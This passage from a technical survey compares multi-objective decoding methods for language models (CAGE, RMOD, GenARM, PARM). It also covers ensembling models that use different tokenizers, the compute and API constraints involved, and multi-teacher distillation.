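| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 | – | – |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 | 262.23 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 | 221.96 | 0.657 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 | 356.32 | 0.828 |

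The gains are large, but they don't show that the game itself caused them. CAGE uses GenARM's reward models but, unlike GenARM, divides out the frozen model, and τ = 0.1 multiplies the incentives by ten. The test did not include a plain weighted sum of the same rewards at a comparable strength. PARM also came last here, although it beat both MOD and GenARM in two earlier studies, so the baselines may have underperformed.

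With humour as a third objective, CAGE's advantage over GenARM was much smaller. Over 31 weightings, CAGE had a hypervolume of 7.26, compared with 7.17 for GenARM, and a mean inner product of 0.723, compared with 0.684. CAGE did better than GenARM when helpfulness had some weight, but worse when only harmlessness and humour did.

### Fairness, cost and whose preferences count

A weighted sum lets gains on one objective make up for losses on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, gaining a point of helpfulness makes up for losing a point of harmlessness, however low harmlessness already is. CAGE keeps this rate and changes only how far the model moves. RMOD counts only the objective with the lowest value, so gains on the others can't make up for it. This suits objectives such as safety, where a serious failure can outweigh many small improvements.

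But RMOD needs the objectives to share a zero point as well as a scale. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses, but it can change which objective RMOD treats as worst. On UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues normalised each reward by its mean and standard deviation on the reference model's responses. The "worst" objective was therefore the one furthest below, or least above, the reference model's average in standard deviations, which may not be the one with the least acceptable result. RMOD does have the advantage that listing the same objective twice doesn't change its exact solution, whereas in an equally weighted sum it doubles that objective's weight relative to the others.

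A fixed weighted sum takes no computation beyond running the component models. RMOD's search for weights makes blockwise selection less than 5% slower. CAGE took 67.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM, because it solves for an equilibrium at every token.

The methods also differ in who decides the balance. Users can set the weights in a weighted sum or in CAGE. Fitted weights reflect the judgement of whoever labelled the calibration answers. RMOD takes no weights, so users can't ask for mostly helpfulness, and the developer's choice of objectives and normalisation determines the result. In the test with ten values, the objectives were the values that appeared most often in the dataset.

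A developer who wants to guarantee some harmlessness and leave the rest to the user could instead set a minimum for it. The decoder would then maximise the user's weighted sum of the objectives, considering only responses whose estimated harmlessness is above that minimum.

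## What running several models together requires

Averaging logits means taking a weighted sum of the models' scores for each vocabulary entry. This makes sense only if entry 500, say, is the same token in every model. Models tuned from the same reference model share its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so their entries match. Models from different developers often have different tokenizers.

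### Different tokenizers

*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name "Sofia", which one model writes in pieces, starting with "So", and another writes as a single token. Suppose both models give "Sofia" a probability of 0.9 as the next name and "Anna" 0.1. The table shows each model's next-token probabilities and the result of combining them with equal weights.

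| | "So" | "Sofia" | "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | Not in vocabulary | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | Almost 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Logit average | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost 1 |

Averaging the probabilities splits the support for "Sofia" between two tokens. Averaging the logits almost always picks "Anna", even though both models favor "Sofia", because each model gives a very low probability to the token the other uses for "Sofia".

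The table matches vocabularies in the simplest way, by merging them into one list. GaC, the method in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (Yu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), averages the models' probabilities over the merged list and samples a token. Each model's tokenizer then splits that token's text in its own way. A model gives probability zero to any token it lacks, as *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains. UniTE, the method in *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), saves computation by merging only each model's most likely tokens.

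Yu and colleagues argue that tokenizers split words differently too rarely to matter. They compared several popular models on 5,000 common English words, and every pair of tokenizers split more than 90% of the words identically. But a mismatch on one of the remaining words can cause lasting errors in the output. If the combination picks "So" as the start of a name that the second model's tokenizer splits differently, the second model has to continue from a beginning that its tokenizer never produces for that name. In Yun and colleagues' illustration, it continues with a stray character and then keeps repeating it.

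Such errors build up in long answers. Yun and colleagues used UniTE to combine two models that scored 72.4% and 74.8% on competition mathematics problems when reasoning step by step. The combination scored 59.6%. On two sets of multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, where the tokenizers did not clash, UniTE scored slightly above the better model on one and slightly below it on the other.

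Their remedy is to combine the models less often. One model drafts several tokens, and the others split the drafted text with their own tokenizers and check it in a single pass. If the drafting model writes "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect" and another model writes it as one token, the method can combine their predictions before or after the word but not inside it. It also skips positions where the models already agree. This raised the mathematics score to 77.6%. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) instead lets each model write its own tokens, as long as no model's text contradicts another's.

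#### Converting predictions to bytes

Converting every model's predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes the mismatch. In the example, both models then assign a probability of 0.9 to the first byte of "Sofia" and 0.1 to the first byte of "Anna", so both kinds of average leave these probabilities unchanged.

Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities has to account for tokens that extend past the text so far. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* illustrates this with the text "Hello wor". If the text is split into the tokens "Hello" and " wor", a small OLMo 2 model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because the tokenizer always writes " world" as one token and " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in training. After "Hello" alone, the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The method therefore lists every valid token sequence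 that covers the text so far, groups the sequences by their next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The list stays short because only the last few bytes can belong to more than one token.

With this conversion, averaging the probabilities of three small models from different developers gave better results than the best of the three on five of seven tasks. The conversion works for tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, the most common type, but not for all tokenizers.

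The main drawback of combining models byte by byte is speed. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so writing it byte by byte takes about 4.5 times as many steps. Chan and colleagues found this method much slower in their tests. Even with bytes, combining models step by step still differs from combining whole responses. The decoder normalises more often, so it has more opportunities to discard information about how much the models disagree.

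### Computation and memory

Averaging the logits of k tuned models takes k forward passes (runs of a model's calculations) per token. The density-ratio rule adds a pass through the reference model unless its exponent is zero. Each model also keeps its own cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. At 16 bits per number, the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB. For Llama 2 7B, the cache adds about half a megabyte per token, or 2 GB for a 4,000-token conversation. Three such models need about 48 GB.

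Running the models on separate GPUs saves less time than one might expect, because each step takes at least as long as the slowest model and the GPUs have to exchange predictions before the next step can start. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that running the models in parallel was only slightly faster than running them one after another.

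A system that averages the models' probabilities can avoid running every model for each token by choosing one at random and running only that one. When a model is chosen again, it processes all the tokens it missed in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. This was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running every model. All the models still have to be in memory, and the method doesn't work for averaging logits, which requires every model's prediction.

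A developer can also run the additional models only when the first one is uncertain about the next token. Yu and colleagues tried this with two models, running the larger one only when the smaller one gave no token a probability above 0.5. They combined predictions for 7.68% of tokens. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 55.6 to 58.0, close to the larger model's 58.2, while the time per token rose only from 28 to 31 milliseconds. This method is poorly suited to combining helpfulness with harmlessness, because a helpfulness model may assign high probabilities to the first tokens of a dangerous answer, and the harmlessness model would then not run when it is needed.

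#### Sharing one base model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed for the parameters. It freezes each of the base model's parameter matrices and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Lin and colleagues trained three sets of these corrections, called adapters, for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The three adapters had 4.59 million parameters combined, or 0.4% of the total.

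The developer can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and add an adapter for each objective. If tuning started from this base model, switching off the adapters also gives the reference model. This doesn't reduce the number of passes or caches, because each adapter changes the intermediate results. But Fu and colleagues note that reading parameters from memory takes most of the time in each step. Software that processes all the adapters in one batch could read the base model only once, which should make the extra passes much faster than running separate models.

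#### Timings with three objectives

Lin and colleagues measured how long a frozen 7B model takes to generate text when guided by 1.1B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows the times for 512 tokens on one NVIDIA A40 GPU.

| Method | Small models trained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MOD, density-ratio version | Three, tuned with DPO | 58.98 s |
| GenARM | Three reward models | 48.39 s |
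| PARM | One reward model that takes the weights as input | 38.96 s |

GenARM runs two more reward models than PARM and takes 9.4 seconds longer, or about 4.7 seconds per model. This suggests that the frozen 7B model takes about 34 of PARM's 39 seconds. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as k times as fast with k objectives, but that can apply only to the reward models, and PARM was 1.24 times as fast as GenARM overall. The density-ratio rule also needs a pass through the untuned small model, which probably explains part of why it takes longer.

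At these speeds, averaging the logits of three tuned 7B models one after another would take about 100 seconds. Small guiding models therefore run much faster, and replacing three of them with one saves relatively little time unless the guiding models are nearly as large as the frozen model.

### Access to the models' predictions

Combining models token by token requires each model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and control over which token comes next. Anyone who runs open models has both. Importance sampling needs less, because the developer can generate complete responses with one model and use the others only to compute the probability of those responses. Best-of-N needs only samples from one model and a way to score them.

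Commercial interfaces generally give too little access to log-probabilities and logits for token-level combination. OpenAI's current interface returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and its reference page, *Create a model response*, lists no setting for changing the logits. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an older OpenAI interface, adds that the available settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the same limit for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI. A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's forum, that a newer Gemini interface lacks the log-probability options. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and for changes to the logits, according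 to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

In principle, a developer could work with the top 20 tokens by requesting one token at a time, combining its probabilities with those of a local model, and sending back the extended text. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3 in a similar way using its 100 most likely tokens. OpenAI's current interface makes this wasteful because the lowest output limit it accepts is 16 tokens, and each step needs only one. The developer also can't calculate the logit average for a word outside a model's top 20, such as the first word of a refusal when a helpfulness model ranks it lower.

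A closed model can supply candidates for importance sampling if its interface gives the log-probability of each token it generates. The developer then scores the finished responses with open tuned models. If the closed model reasons before answering, however, the log-probabilities of the visible answer depend on that reasoning, so adding them up doesn't give the probability of the answer given the prompt alone, which the importance weights require. Best-of-N avoids this problem and works even with Anthropic's compatible interface, which returns only one response per request.

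### Distilling several models into one

A developer who expects heavy use can run the extra models only during training, when a single student model learns to imitate them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes responses and a teacher model computes next-token probabilities at every position. Training then reduces KL(s ‖ π_i), the divergence of the student's predictions s from those of teacher i.

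With several teachers, training can reduce the weighted sum of these divergences. The logit average minimises this sum, so the student learns that distribution. The developer can run just one teacher per response, because choosing teacher i with probability w_i gives the same loss on average. If each update treats the text so far as fixed, the student learns the token-level combination. If training also counts how each token affects the loss on later tokens, the target becomes the response-level combination, including the agreement factor that token-level decoders leave out.

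#### How laboratories use it

Several technical reports from 2026 describe multi-teacher distillation, mainly as a way to collect skills in one model rather than to blend preferences. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers for a student with 250 billion parameters. Four of them cover preferences and alignment: instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher. According to the report, the original rewards are left out because they are already implicit in the specialists' probabilities. The density-ratio rule is based on the same idea.

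*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher supervises the student, and the student learns from that teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Computing and transferring these probabilities takes substantial resources when there are many large teachers. *Motif 3* (2026), whose student learned from seven specialists, reports using only the probability the teacher gives to each token the student wrote. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is one number per position instead of 100,000.

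*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that distillation from new teachers can also erode skills the student already had. It cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered. Simpler methods may be nearly as good. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on text the student had not written matched the on-policy version, and averaging the models' parameters recovered most of the gains.

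#### What the user loses

The finished student runs without the teachers and needs only one forward pass per token and one cache. But users can no longer change the weight given to each teacher for each request. When each prompt has a single teacher, there are no such weights to change. If the question about which animals to hunt goes to the safety teacher, the student learns that teacher's answer, even though another user might have wanted one closer to the helpfulness teacher's.

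A developer could keep some of this flexibility by distilling the logit average at many weightings and including each weighting in the student's prompt. Training would then need several teachers for the same prompts, and adding an objective later would require retraining the student.
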